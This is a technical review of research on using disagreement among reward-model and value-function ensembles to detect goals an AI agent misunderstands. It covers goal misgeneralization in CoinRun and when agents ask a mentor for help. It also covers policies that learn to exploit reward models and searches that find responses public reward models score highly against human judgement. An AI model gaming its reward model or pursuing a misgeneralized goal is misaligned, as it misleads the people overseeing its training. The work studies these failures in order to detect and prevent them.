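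Another experiment changed the environment but kept the instructions the same. It made all red squares immovable, though almost every instruction could still be carried out in some way. Success on instructions about red squares fell from 98% to 52%. Training the policy further with rewards from the frozen reward model raised success to 69.3%. The reward model's interpretation of the instructions was still accurate enough to teach the policy some new ways of carrying them out.

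In a second task, the agent had to arrange blocks into shapes such as an L. People judged 92% of its attempts correct when the board held only the four blocks it needed, but 24% when there were also four blocks of another colour. The agent still tended towards the right shape, but the extra blocks got in its way, so the low score mostly reflected trouble reaching the goal. All these experiments used one reward model, so they didn't measure disagreement.

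An agent can also have a low success rate because it misunderstands its instructions, even when it can reach every target. In *DAIL*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained agents on numbered instructions, each standing for one of ten positions in a small grid world. The dataset always contained 1,024 random paths. The agents did well with fewer than 16 instructions but much worse as the number grew towards 512, which left only about two paths per instruction. Doubling the size of the network did not prevent the drop.

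### What an ensemble of value functions measures

A *value function* predicts the total future reward if the agent follows its policy π from situation *s* towards goal *g*:

$$V^\pi(s,g)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,g)\Big]$$

A value prediction depends on what counts as success, how the world responds to actions and how skilled the policy is. The members of a value ensemble can disagree about any of these. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2022) adds that a value can be uncertain because the value function never trained on the situation.

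Suppose arriving at the exit is worth 1 and there is no discounting, so the value is the chance of arriving. In one maze, the blue door is behind a wall, and the agent reaches the red window 90% of the time. Two value functions trained on the "reach a door" reward predict 0, and two trained on the "reach a red object" reward predict 0.9. In another maze, the exit is clearly a red door, but it lies beyond a corridor the agent has never tried. Two value functions predict 0 because they treat the corridor as blocked, and two predict 0.9 because they treat it as open. The standard deviation of the four predictions is 0.45 in both mazes, although the goal is ambiguous only in the first.

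Combining every reward model with every estimate of the world and the agent's skill can separate these causes. Let *V_ij* be the value under reward model *i* and estimate *j*. With *K* reward models and a full grid of combinations, the variance splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(V_{ij})=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_i\big(\bar V_{i}\big)}_{\text{meaning}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_i \mathrm{Var}_j\big(V_{ij}\big)}_{\text{world and skill}}$$

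Here V̄*ᵢ* is the average value under reward model *i*. The total variance is 0.2025 in both examples, but it all comes from meaning in the maze with the window and from world and skill in the maze with the corridor. *EUBRL* (2025) also defines separate variances for rewards and for the results of actions, then adds their square roots, which suits an agent that explores to reduce both.

If all the value functions learn from the same reward rule, they share one interpretation of the goal, so their disagreement can reflect only uncertainty about the world or the agent's skill, or gaps in training. Researchers have used this kind of disagreement in value ensembles to choose practice goals.

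### Choosing practice goals by disagreement

A *curriculum* is the order in which an agent practises its goals. In *Automatic Curriculum Learning through Value Disagreement*, Zhang, Abbeel and Pinto (2020) used three value functions to pick goals that were neither too easy nor too hard. They supplied the reward rule, which gave 0 when the agent was close enough to the goal and −1 at every other step. Before each episode, the method drew a random set of goals, calculated the standard deviation δ(*g*) of the three predictions for each goal, and picked one with probability proportional to δ(*g*).

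For example, suppose an episode lasts 50 steps and the value functions make these predictions for three goals:

| Goal | Predicted values | Standard deviation | Chance of practising it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby | −10, −11, −10 | 0.47 | 5% |
| At the edge of the agent's ability | −50, −30, −45 | 8.50 | 90% |
| Far beyond its ability | −50, −50, −49 | 0.47 | 5% |

The agent sometimes reaches a goal at the edge of its ability by luck, which gives the value functions mixed evidence to learn from. In most of 16 simulated tasks with robot arms, robot hands and mazes, the method learned from less experience than the methods it was compared with. In the mazes, ten value functions worked no better than three.

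Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *DISCOVER*, directed practice towards a single hard target *g\**. Their method uses the average *V* and standard deviation σ of six value functions. From the goals that the agent has already reached at least once, it chooses the one that maximises

$$\alpha\big[V(s_0,g)+\beta\,\sigma(s_0,g)\big]+(1-\alpha)\big[V(g,g^*)+\beta\,\sigma(g,g^*)\big]$$

The left-hand bracketed part favours goals that the agent can reach from its starting point *s*₀ but doesn't yet reach reliably. The right-hand part favours goals from which the target looks close or might be close. The method raises α when the agent fails too often and lowers it when the agent succeeds too often. Aiming for about 50% success worked best.

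Disagreement was greatest at the border of the region the agent had already reached. *DISCOVER* solved mazes with up to six dimensions, while methods that ignored the target consistently failed in more than three. The uncertainty about getting from *g* to the target made little difference, so the researchers replaced it with σ(*s*₀, *g*).

*Diversify & Conquer* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2023) came closer to an ensemble of reward models. Each of its classifiers predicts whether a given situation meets a given goal. The classifiers are trained on the goal itself, labelled as a success, and on situations the agent has visited, labelled as failures. Training also adds the mutual-information penalty from DivDis, applied to situations from anywhere in the environment. The classifiers therefore agree about situations the agent has visited and tend to disagree about those it hasn't.

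This helps to find unexplored areas, but the goals are never unclear, because each is a particular situation to reach. If engineers used such an ensemble to detect goals the agent does not understand, it could flag "go to the red door" only because the door was in an unvisited room.

### Why a safety check avoids what a curriculum seeks

These methods send the agent towards disagreement, whereas the detector would stop it there. One reason for the difference is that failure does less harm in a simulator. A failed attempt there only wastes some computation, and a curriculum that targets 50% success is designed so that half of the attempts fail. Outside the simulator, pursuing the wrong outcome can do real damage.

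The other reason is that practice can resolve disagreement about value but not about meaning. A curriculum has a correct reward rule, so every attempt reveals whether the agent reached the goal, and the value functions should converge as attempts accumulate. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this effect mathematically, with uncertainty about how the world works carrying over into the values and vanishing as data accumulate. But if the agent walks to the red window, it still doesn't know whether the window was the exit, because its only rewards come from the reward models that disagree. That information has to come from a person or some other new source.

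Even a curriculum should avoid impossible goals. *SUN* proves that its score is zero for any goal that no policy can reach, while a score based only on novelty would be highest for such goals because the agent never visits them. An agent may be able to learn why a goal is impossible. *MAGELLAN* (2025), which predicts how much an agent will learn from practising a goal, grouped impossible goals partly by the missing object, such as water in tasks that involved growing something.

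An unfamiliar goal can still be clear and reachable. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, trained simulated robots only on fixed datasets. In some tests, the robot had to push a box to the left side of a table after training only on the right. Every goal was a position, so its meaning was clear. Their best method succeeded 91.2% of the time on nine familiar tasks and 70.9% on 17 tasks with unseen goals or starting positions. Success rates on those 17 tasks ranged from 25.1% for sliding a puck to a distant target to 99.9% for reaching to the left. If a detector had flagged all 17 tasks, most of the attempts it stopped would have succeeded.

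Yang and colleagues also used disagreement during training, giving more weight to combinations of situation and goal on which the value functions disagreed. This added 4.5 percentage points on the unfamiliar tasks. In combinations with high disagreement, the situation and goal were farther apart on average, which suggests that disagreement tracked difficulty. A more cautious method, which lowers the predicted value of unfamiliar actions, averaged only 46.5% on the unfamiliar tasks. Caution during training can apparently leave an agent unable to reach goals that it could otherwise reach.

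### A test that uses both ensembles

An ensemble of reward models and an ensemble of value functions could together distinguish unclear goals from unreachable ones. The following test is derived from the definitions above, not from experiments.

The reward models first score a varied set of outcomes, including some that the agent can't produce itself. Those outcomes matter in the maze where the blue door and the red window are both behind walls. All the value functions would correctly predict 0 there under either interpretation of "exit", so only the reward models could reveal that the word is ambiguous.

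If the reward models disagree, a person needs to clarify the goal before the value estimates are very informative. If they agree, and at least one outcome counts as a success, engineers can train several value functions on the agreed reward and compare their predictions.

| Reward models | Value functions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Disagree about which outcomes succeed | Any result | The meaning is open |
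| Agree, with some successes | Agree on a high value | The agent understands the goal and can reach it |
| Agree, with some successes | Agree on a low value | The agent understands the goal but will probably fail |
| Agree, with some successes | Disagree | The goal is at the edge of the agent's ability, or in an unfamiliar part of the world |
| Agree that nothing succeeds | Any result | The outcomes may not include a success, or no model recognises one |

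A shared low value applies only to the current policy, so it doesn't prove that success is impossible. The value functions might also agree only because none of them was trained near the goal. Practice in a simulator could help check both possibilities.

Comparing average values can also hide differences because, as Xie and colleagues point out, two tasks can have the same expected reward but different reward distributions. For instance, a guaranteed reward of 0.5 has the same average as an even chance of 0 or 1. Value functions that predict the whole distribution would distinguish these cases.

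Using reachability to decide what a goal means is also risky. People usually ask for things they believe are possible, so if the agent can reach only the red window, that is some evidence that the window is the exit. But an agent that relied on this would tend to choose whichever interpretation was easiest to carry out.

### A goal state missing from the training data

*Dueling World Models* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports a case that might fool this test. The agent navigated a grid world with four rooms by imagining the results of its actions and looking for a plan that ended at the goal. During data collection, each episode ended as soon as the agent touched the goal, so none of the 200,000 recorded steps began on the goal square.

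The agent's *encoder*, the network that turns each board into an internal representation, had therefore never learned to represent an agent standing on the goal. When the researchers decoded the agent's position from that representation, the result was off by 10.5 squares at the goal and by about 0.005 squares everywhere else. No imagined plan could end at the goal, so planning succeeded 0% of the time. The usual measures of how well the model predicted movements and positions looked perfect because they covered only situations like those in the training data. When the researchers let the agent walk through the goal while collecting data, success rose to 100% and those measures didn't change.

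To a person, the goal was clear and easy to reach. The agent used only one model, so there was no disagreement to measure, but every member of an ensemble trained on the same data would have had the same gap. If the members had misplaced the goal square in different ways, their reward scores might have diverged enough to reveal the problem. If they had all rated every plan as a failure, the agent would have seemed unable to reach the goal, when it actually couldn't recognise success. Engineers who have a real example of success can check for this by adding it to the outcomes that the reward models score. If the models rate it as a failure, low values don't show whether the agent can reach the goal.

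## Tests on language-model reward models

For a language model, the prompt is the goal, so an ensemble of reward models that score responses is already close to a detector of goals the model does not understand. Researchers have tested such ensembles since at least 2022. Most were concerned with policies that learn to exploit a reward model, so they kept the prompts familiar and let the responses change. Their results provide a fair amount of evidence about how disagreement behaves when responses become unusual, but much less about how it behaves when prompts are unusual.

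### Twenty-five reward models with similar accuracy

In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues ran the most thorough of these tests. They pretrained the language model T5 five times, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each of the five models five times on the same human judgements, again with different seeds. This produced 25 reward models for each task at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters.

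On familiar data, the 25 models were about equally accurate. The largest ones identified the better of two summaries of a Reddit post 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points between models. For replies in a dialogue, the average was 69.2% and the standard deviation was 0.6 points.

The differences appeared when each model had to pick the best of many summaries that a policy had written for the same post. For the largest models, two reward models picked the same summary this often:

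| Summaries to choose from | Different pretraining | Same pretraining | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 86% | 50% |
| 16 | 40% | 57% | 6% |
| 64 | 26% | 43% | 2% |

Agreement would decrease down each column anyway, because a set of 64 summaries contains more near-ties than a set of two. The difference between the columns is more informative. All these models learned from the same judgements and were about equally accurate, but those with the same pretraining agreed much more often, as Gleave and Irving had suspected.

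The scores follow the same pattern. A typical summary scored 0.67. The best of 64 summaries scored 2.88 under the model that picked it, 2.63 under models with the same pretraining and 2.35 under models with different pretraining. The apparent improvement therefore shrank to almost nine-tenths of its size under models with the same pretraining, and to only about three-quarters under models with different pretraining.

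Eisenstein and colleagues also trained a policy on one of the reward models by reinforcement learning and, every 2,000 steps, measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked its latest summaries of each test post. The average Spearman correlation fell during training, especially when the penalty for moving away from the policy's original behaviour was weak. The correlation was also substantially lower for pairs with different pretraining. The posts came from the same set throughout, so the change must have come from the summaries. The summaries had probably become less like the reward models' training data, but they may also have become more like one another, which would make any ranking of them less stable.

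Ensembles did improve the choice of responses. A larger reward model, trained on the same data, compared each chosen response with one from the original policy. These are the win rates for the largest members, in ensembles of five:

| How the response was chosen | Best of 64 summaries | Best of 32 dialogue replies |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Average of members with the same pretraining | 87.3% | 80.5% |
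| Average of members with different pretraining | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| The same average minus the members' standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |

The last row matters most for the detector. Subtracting the standard deviation penalises disagreement, which made the choices slightly worse with the largest models but helped a little with the smallest models on summaries, raising the win rate from 72.1% to 73.1%. Most of the ensemble's benefit apparently came from averaging out its members' separate errors, so the amount of disagreement was little help in choosing an answer.

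### Faults that all the members shared

Reinforcement learning also produced undesirable patterns that the ensemble failed to prevent. In the human dialogue data, about 8% of replies were lists, and lists were no more common among preferred replies than among rejected ones. After a policy was trained on the ensemble's average score, about half of its replies were lists. When a separate policy was trained on each of the five members, the same happened for three of them.

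Summaries of Reddit posts became about twice as long, and the longest run of text they shared with the post also doubled. People had slightly preferred summaries that were longer and copied more, and training exaggerated both preferences. A third task rewarded summaries of news articles for being consistent with the article. The policies learned to write short summaries with few numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contain an error.

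Eisenstein and colleagues report that every member of the ensemble treated these habits as improvements. They argue that an ensemble expresses uncertainty well near the boundary between better and worse responses, but that training can push responses far from it, where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way.

The prompts here were familiar, but an unfamiliar prompt could cause the same problem. Suppose every reward model in the ensemble has learned that people prefer warm condolence letters. If a prompt requests a condolence letter in the form of a court filing, the models might all rank the warmest draft first, whatever its form. The detector would not flag the prompt, even though the training data didn't establish how much the legal form should count.

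### Changing the prompt and the response separately

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* tested the two kinds of shift separately in 2023, using one reward model rather than an ensemble. The model was trained to judge English summaries of English texts. The researchers translated the texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, then checked whether the model still gave the higher score to the summary people had preferred. They also measured its *calibration error*, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

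| Text to summarise (prompt) | Summaries (responses) | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, compared with two points for translating the texts. Machine translation could have caused some of the larger drop by blurring the differences in quality that people had noticed.

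In a second experiment, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced words at random in the summaries and prompts. A few changes to the summaries made the model overconfident, because its accuracy fell faster than its confidence. With many changes, its confidence fell too, and it became better calibrated than on normal summaries. Changes to the prompts had much less effect. Even when the prompts were completely random, accuracy and confidence fell less than the researchers expected.

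That last result counts against the detector, because it suggests that the model's scores depended largely on how good a summary looked on its own, not on whether it matched the text. If every member of an ensemble scored this way, each would rank a given set of responses in nearly the same order under any prompt, so an unfamiliar prompt would add almost no disagreement. The model was small by today's standards, and newer models' scores may depend more on the prompt.

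The same researchers proposed a way to detect unfamiliar inputs with a single reward model. It adapts the *energy score*, which researchers already used to detect unfamiliar inputs to image classifiers. For a prompt *x* and two responses, the score is

$$E(x,y_1,y_2) = -\log\big(e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}\big)$$

The energy is high when both responses have low rewards. Rewards of 2 and 1 give an energy of −2.31, and rewards of −1 and −2 give 0.69. The rewards differ by one point in both cases, so the model is equally confident about which response is better. The energy changes only because the level of the rewards does, and comparisons between responses to the same prompt do not determine that level. A familiar prompt with two poor responses could also have a high energy.

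The score still worked to some extent, with an AUROC of 0.73 for translated summaries, 0.63 for translated texts and 0.77 when both were translated. The researchers also report a second measure. By its usual definition, a threshold that let through 95% of familiar examples would also let through about 71% of those with translated texts. The paper did not compare energy with disagreement, but the two could complement each other. When all the members give every response a low score, disagreement may be small, but the energy would be high.

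The experiment changed the situation by using translated texts but kept the goal of summarising them, so the prompts were unfamiliar only in a narrow sense.

### Ten heads that disagreed about easy questions

The ten heads of the ensemble that Banerjee and colleagues built in 2025 disagree too much. They gave widely different scores even to a plain answer to the question of who created Superman. A detector looks for disagreement above the normal level, which is hard to find when the normal level is this high. The heads might disagree even more about an unfamiliar request, but Banerjee and colleagues did not compare familiar prompts with unfamiliar ones.

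Training normally penalises a policy for moving away from its original behaviour. To make training more cautious, the researchers multiplied this penalty by the variance of the ten scores for each response. They trained 80 small GPT-2 policies with the ordinary penalty and 80 with the new one, and treated a larger reward model's scores as the true reward. The chance of ending up worse than the original policy was 29% with the ordinary penalty and 5% with the new one. The average rewards were similar, at 0.31 and 0.34.

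The benefit may have come simply from a stronger penalty, rather than from the heads disagreeing in the right places. If the variance was as high as on the benchmark prompts, where it averaged more than 4, the new penalty was several times stronger overall. The comparison didn't include a penalty that was equally strong for every response, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from varying the penalty with the heads' disagreement.

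### Searching for responses that a second model rejects

Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy to find responses that one reward model scored highly and another scored low. They measured how disagreement related to quality in a simulation where a large reward model stood in for human judgement. The correlation was −0.05 on a policy's ordinary responses, so disagreement provided almost no information about quality there, but it was −0.70 on responses from the search.

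Neither number directly measures how well disagreement detects errors. Two models can both correctly give a bad response a low score, so disagreement can correlate with scoring errors without correlating with quality. The −0.70 probably also results largely from how the search measured disagreement. It subtracted 8 to 12 times the second model's score from the first model's, so the measure was high mainly when the second model's score was low.

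The researchers then attacked three of the best public reward models of the time. An attack counted as successful if the reward model preferred the new response to an ordinary one but a judge preferred the ordinary one. The success rates depended on the judge:

| Reward model under attack | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Llama 405B as judge | Example of a response it scored highly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
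| Skywork 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | Repeats the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | Contains gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | Has no punctuation |

Training a policy for too long on the same reward models produced responses that the models scored too highly only 18% to 24% of the time, according to the human judges.

Disagreement alone would not have achieved these rates. A stricter test in the simulation required a response's true quality to be far below average. The full method passed this test 93% of the time. When the researchers gave the two reward models equal weight, so that the search maximised the plain difference between their scores, the rate fell to 16%. In the attacks on public models, the second score came from a separately developed reward model rather than another model trained on the same data.

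The attacks mostly failed to transfer between reward models, as expected, because the search can only find faults that the second model doesn't share. It would have missed faults such as rewarding long summaries, which every ensemble member did in the 2023 experiments.

Retraining on the disputed responses helped. The researchers paired each one with an ordinary response that had scored above average, labelled the ordinary one as better, and added about 1,000 of these pairs to the training data. After two rounds, their search could no longer find successful attacks. Policies trained on the new reward models improved for two to three times as many steps before declining. Accuracy on a standard benchmark rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, and adding many more pairs made the resulting policies worse. The whole procedure took about three times as much computation as ordinary training.

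This retraining needs no human labels because it assumes that the ordinary response is better. For an unfamiliar goal, the ordinary response could be worse. If someone asks for a condolence letter in the form of a court filing, the ordinary response is a normal letter. The reward models might disagree about a draft that follows the legal form, and retraining would then teach them to score it below the normal letter.

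### More disagreement with fewer errors

Comparing disagreement on new and familiar prompts works only if higher disagreement means the same thing for both. Two 2026 studies give reasons to doubt that it does.

Formenti and colleagues trained two language models to produce more disputed comparisons. The average variance rose, but the share of comparisons on which the ensemble contradicted the AI judge fell from 34.3% to 19.4%. The trained models may have written pairs with clearer differences in quality, which would generally be easier to judge.

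Among the new comparisons, those with high variance had an error rate of about 30%, well above the average. Disagreement therefore still helped to rank comparisons from the same source by how likely they were to be wrong, but the source with more disagreement had fewer errors.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports a similar mismatch between the ensemble's uncertainty and distance from the reward model's training data. It compared policies trained with different penalties for moving away from their starting behaviour, and used the internal features of one ensemble member to measure how far their responses were from the centre of the training data. At each higher penalty level, the responses were closer to the centre, but the ensemble was more uncertain about them.

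The paper suggests an explanation involving responses that had become too similar. This similarity might also have contributed to the falling rank correlations in the 2023 experiments. Distance from a single centre is a crude measure of familiarity because a dataset can contain many separate clusters. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat disagreement as a direct measure of how unfamiliar an input is.

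### The missing test of unfamiliar prompts

No study from 2026 appears to have measured how well disagreement among reward models detects unfamiliar prompts. *RewardUQ*, the broadest comparison of methods, did not test this. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) came closer, because it rewrote its prompts to be more varied and complex. It then selected the responses on which the scores of each pair among ten public reward models differed most. But it used this disagreement to choose hard test cases for ranking the models, not to identify unfamiliar prompts.

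*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) offers another alternative to an ensemble: a second network trained to predict a single reward model's internal features on a policy's ordinary responses. A large prediction error marks a response as unusual. The method worked fairly well even when its training prompts came from a different source than the reward model's. This makes it easier to catch odd responses, but it may also mean that the error depends little on the prompt.

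The existing tests therefore support using disagreement to notice some unfamiliar answers, but they provide little evidence about unfamiliar goals. An unfamiliar goal might still be flagged indirectly, since strange requests often lead to strange answers. The energy score was most accurate when both the text and the summaries were in another language. Indirect detection fails, however, when the policy misunderstands a request and writes an ordinary answer.

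A direct test would keep the responses fixed and change only the prompt. Engineers could collect 20 draft condolence letters, some ordinary and some written as court filings. Each reward model in the ensemble would score all 20 drafts twice, once as responses to a request for a condolence letter and once as responses to a request for one written as a court filing. Any increase in disagreement would come from the change of prompt. Repeating this with many familiar and unfamiliar requests would give an AUROC for how well disagreement detects unfamiliar goals.

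*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) plans to select training prompts by disagreement, but warns that prompts with high disagreement may simply be longer or lead to wordier responses. The prompts would therefore need to be of similar length.

The members should also score the drafts with the prompt replaced by random words. If a member ranks the drafts in the same order, it is probably scoring them without using the prompt, so its agreement with the other members is not evidence that it understood the request.

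## Tests in games where agents pursue the wrong goal

A warning is useful only if it comes before the agent pursues the wrong goal. Games suit this test because researchers know the true goal and can see exactly when a detector reacts. The most relevant experiments use CoinRun, where an agent trained with the coin at the far right runs past the coin when it is placed elsewhere. These experiments test the detection of unfamiliar situations, not unfamiliar goals. None of the experiments described here used disagreement between reward models as the warning.

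### Asking for help in CoinRun

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a CoinRun agent could avoid the wrong goal by asking for help. They trained a "weak" agent on ordinary levels and an "expert" agent on levels with the coin in random places. The weak agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. At each step, a detector calculated a score, and if the score passed a threshold, the expert chose the next move before control returned to the weak agent. They compared detectors at the same rate of asking for help, because the burden of a request depends on the application.

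Five of the detectors used only the weak agent's probabilities for its possible moves, on the theory that an agent in an unfamiliar situation would be less sure what to do. They measured the highest probability, the probability of the move the agent made, the raw network outputs behind each of these, and the entropy of all the probabilities. The thresholds came from values recorded on ordinary levels. For example, the agent might ask for help whenever its highest probability fell below the 20th percentile of those values.

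All five detectors did better than never asking for help, but asking at random, with a fixed probability at each step, did significantly better than any of them. The weak agent rarely asked for help when it met the coin. It mostly asked after reaching the far wall, when it had already gone after the wrong goal.

The thresholds show the same problem. A threshold at the 20th percentile leads, by definition, to requests on 20% of steps in ordinary levels. The rate in the new levels was also very nearly 20%, and the rates for the other percentiles matched similarly. The weak agent was therefore about as sure of its moves in the new levels as in the old ones. This corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.5 for telling new levels from old ones step by step.

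Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns to map ordinary inputs close to a central point and flags inputs that land far from it. With the game image as input, it barely beat the five earlier detectors, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. With the weak agent's internal features as input, it did about as well as asking at random. The requests were spread throughout the level, with no apparent connection to the coin.

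Since even random requests helped a lot, a higher score doesn't show that a detector has recognised anything.

### Why the detectors missed the coin

To find out how much better a detector could do, the researchers trained two request policies directly on levels with randomly placed coins. One received the game image and the other received the weak agent's internal features. Both did far better than every other method, and even better than the expert playing alone. They asked for help on these shares of steps:

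| Input to the request policy | Coin present | Coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Game image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Weak agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The first policy learned to query when the coin appeared. The second queried mostly near ledges, where many of the coins were, and queried less often when a coin was present. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the weak agent's features don't represent the coin, because its training preserved only information immediately relevant to the reward.

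That conclusion may be slightly too strong. The second policy might have relied on ledges because they were an easier cue, even if the features contained a little information about the coin. The coin did slightly affect Langosco and colleagues' original agent. A more direct test would be to train a classifier to tell from the features whether a coin is in view.

The diagnosis also matters for building reward ensembles. Output heads on the agent's own frozen network would all share this limitation, whereas members that process the image themselves could learn to recognise the coin. The first request policy did so, but it had the advantage of training on levels where the coin's position varied.

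That advantage isn't normally available. In *YRC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark where a novice agent must decide when to hand control to an expert, researchers have to choose the agent's policy for making these requests without access to the expert or the test tasks.

### An ensemble that did not beat random requests

Czempin, Trinh and colleagues (2026) added an ensemble in a follow-up study. Plaut summarises the results in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*. In this version, once the agent asks for help, the expert, now called a mentor, plays the rest of the level. The random baseline now decides whether to ask only once, at the start of each level. Neither the ensemble nor Deep SVDD beat this baseline.

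Two simple rules did best. Under one, the agent asks when the probability of its most likely move falls below a threshold. Under the other, it asks with a fixed probability at every step.

Plaut lists the paper as under submission and doesn't describe the ensemble's members. They could have been policies or value functions, and nothing in the summary suggests they were reward models. The result is a reason to doubt ensembles in this setting, but not a test of disagreement about reward.

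The fixed-chance rule chooses when to ask in the same way as the 2024 random baseline. It can do well without detecting anything, because a failing agent usually plays for longer. Suppose the chance of asking is 0.5% per step. If the agent gets the coin after 50 steps, the chance that it has asked for help is 22%. If it is still at the wall after 500 steps, the chance is 92%. Most of the mentor's time therefore goes to levels the agent is failing, which a decision at the start of the level can't achieve.

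The new handover rule probably also explains why the highest move probability did better than in 2024. The expert can now go all the way back to the coin, whereas in 2024 it made a single move at the wall before the weak agent took over again.

Both rules benefit because the wrong goal in CoinRun is harmless. Plaut makes this point about the fixed-chance rule and suggests changing the game so that the agent dies when it reaches the wrong goal. A request at the wall would then come too late. The game also makes it hard to tell good methods from bad ones. Average rewards in Plaut's chart range from roughly 8.2 to 9.6 out of 10, so even the unaided agent got the coin in about four-fifths of the levels or more.

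Plaut suspects that these detectors were not designed for a change as subtle as a small yellow object in a new place. Plaut and colleagues have also proved guarantees for agents that ask for help, but the proofs assume that an agent can measure exactly how unfamiliar a situation is.

### Value ensembles and falls into lava

The earlier paper *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) had more success with ensembles, though it tested for familiar dangers rather than wrong goals. Its first experiments used a board of 25 squares containing one goal and one square of lava. The agents used *Q-networks*, which predict the future reward for each possible action. An agent with a single network sometimes walked into lava on new boards even after training on 1,000 others. Averaging the predictions of nine separately trained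 networks significantly reduced these accidents.

A classifier that blocked dangerous moves also reduced them, but it was apparently too cautious. With more than 100 training boards, an agent with the classifier solved fewer new boards than one without it.

The researchers then trained five agents on a simplified CoinRun in which lava was the only hazard. Combining the agents' choices did not significantly reduce falls. However, the agents' value functions provided some warning through the score

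$$U = \alpha\mu + \beta\sigma$$

where μ is the average of the five predicted values, σ is their standard deviation, and α and β are weights. When the agents had trained on only ten levels, including σ improved predictions of a fall on the next step. It helped less for predicting falls within ten steps, or when the agents had trained on more levels.

In this game, a warning one step before the agent lands in the lava is usually too late, because the agent jumps several steps earlier and can't avoid the lava once it is in the air. To prevent the landing at that point, a supervisor would need some way to intervene that the agent doesn't have.

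The levels were new, but the agent had seen lava in training and the coin was still on the right. Disagreement between value functions could help predict a fall without detecting a wrong goal. If all five value functions had learned to predict a reward at the right-hand wall, as the critic in the original CoinRun experiment had, their estimates would have agreed even as the agent ran past a coin.

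### Altered physics and faulty sensors

Ensembles looked very promising in an early comparison of detectors for reinforcement learning. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, altered the physics of simple control tasks and corrupted the images in the video game Pong. They compared ensembles with two methods that randomly switch off parts of a single network and measure how much its output varies. MC Dropout switches off units, and MC DropConnect switches off connections. These were each method's best AUROCs on the two physical tasks:

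| Task | Ensemble | MC Dropout | MC DropConnect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.993 | 0.780 | 0.992 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 0.619 | 0.727 | 0.726 |

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro concluded that ensembles were the best method overall, partly because their results varied least between trials. But each number in the table is a method's best result across many altered versions of the task, so typical performance is worse. The ensemble scored 0.993 when the pole was four times its usual length, but 0.833 when gravity was ten times its usual strength.

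Results on a newer benchmark, *OOD-RL-Bench*, are less favourable to ensembles. Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on nine faults in a simulated lunar lander, such as noisy sensors and a stuck engine control. One detector was an ensemble of models trained on resampled data to predict what would happen next, and it used the variance of their predictions to detect faults. It came fourth, with an average AUROC of 0.720. A detector based on patterns over time scored 0.839, and one that estimated how common each observation was scored 0.730.

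The best detector, with an average of 0.874, also used an ensemble of prediction models, but it compared their predictions with what happened rather than with each other. A detector for unfamiliar goals can't do the same, because it would need to know the true reward for an outcome, which isn't available when the goal is ambiguous.

Mittag and colleagues also controlled for a problem that affects the CoinRun results, which is that some scores drift upwards during an episode even when nothing is wrong. They compared each score after a fault with the score at the same step of a normal run, and one detector that had seemed good fell to 0.539. The fixed-chance rule in CoinRun would get exactly 0.5, because its chance of asking is the same in every level. Yet it was one of the two best ways to raise the agent's reward, so a method can be good at getting help to an agent even if it can't detect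 what is unfamiliar.

Some faults were difficult for every detector. The best AUROC was 0.697 for delayed observations and 0.636 for a fault that affected only one of the four engine commands. Each delayed observation looks normal on its own, just as every object in a CoinRun level is familiar when the coin has moved. Both benchmarks changed the sensors or the physics but not the goal.

### A faulty reward model behind a good policy

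Even if disagreement between reward models reliably revealed their errors, it might reveal little about the policy, a separate network that may have learned a different goal. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this gap between reward model and policy in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* by training two agents on the same reward model.

The first agent learned alongside the reward model, which was trained on simulated human comparisons of the agent's behaviour. The researchers then froze the reward model and used it to train a second agent from scratch. If the reward model had captured the goal, the second agent should have done about as well as the first.

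One experiment used a grid world with two rooms joined by a doorway, where the true reward came from staying in the inner room. The first agents usually stayed there, so the comparisons contained little information about the outer room. Individual reward models gave some unfamiliar squares falsely high scores, which didn't harm the first agents but made the second agents unreliable. Some did much better than the first agents, and almost as many did much worse, earning almost no reward.

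The researchers then used the average of five reward models, trained on resampled data and normalised separately. Each second agent then did at least as well as the corresponding first agent, whose performance hardly changed. Averaging probably helped because the models gave falsely high scores in different places. If so, the models must have disagreed about the outer room, and their disagreement could have served as a warning, although the researchers didn't use it that way. The warning would have correctly flagged a problem with the reward models, but one that was mostly irrelevant to the first agent because it rarely went to the outer room.

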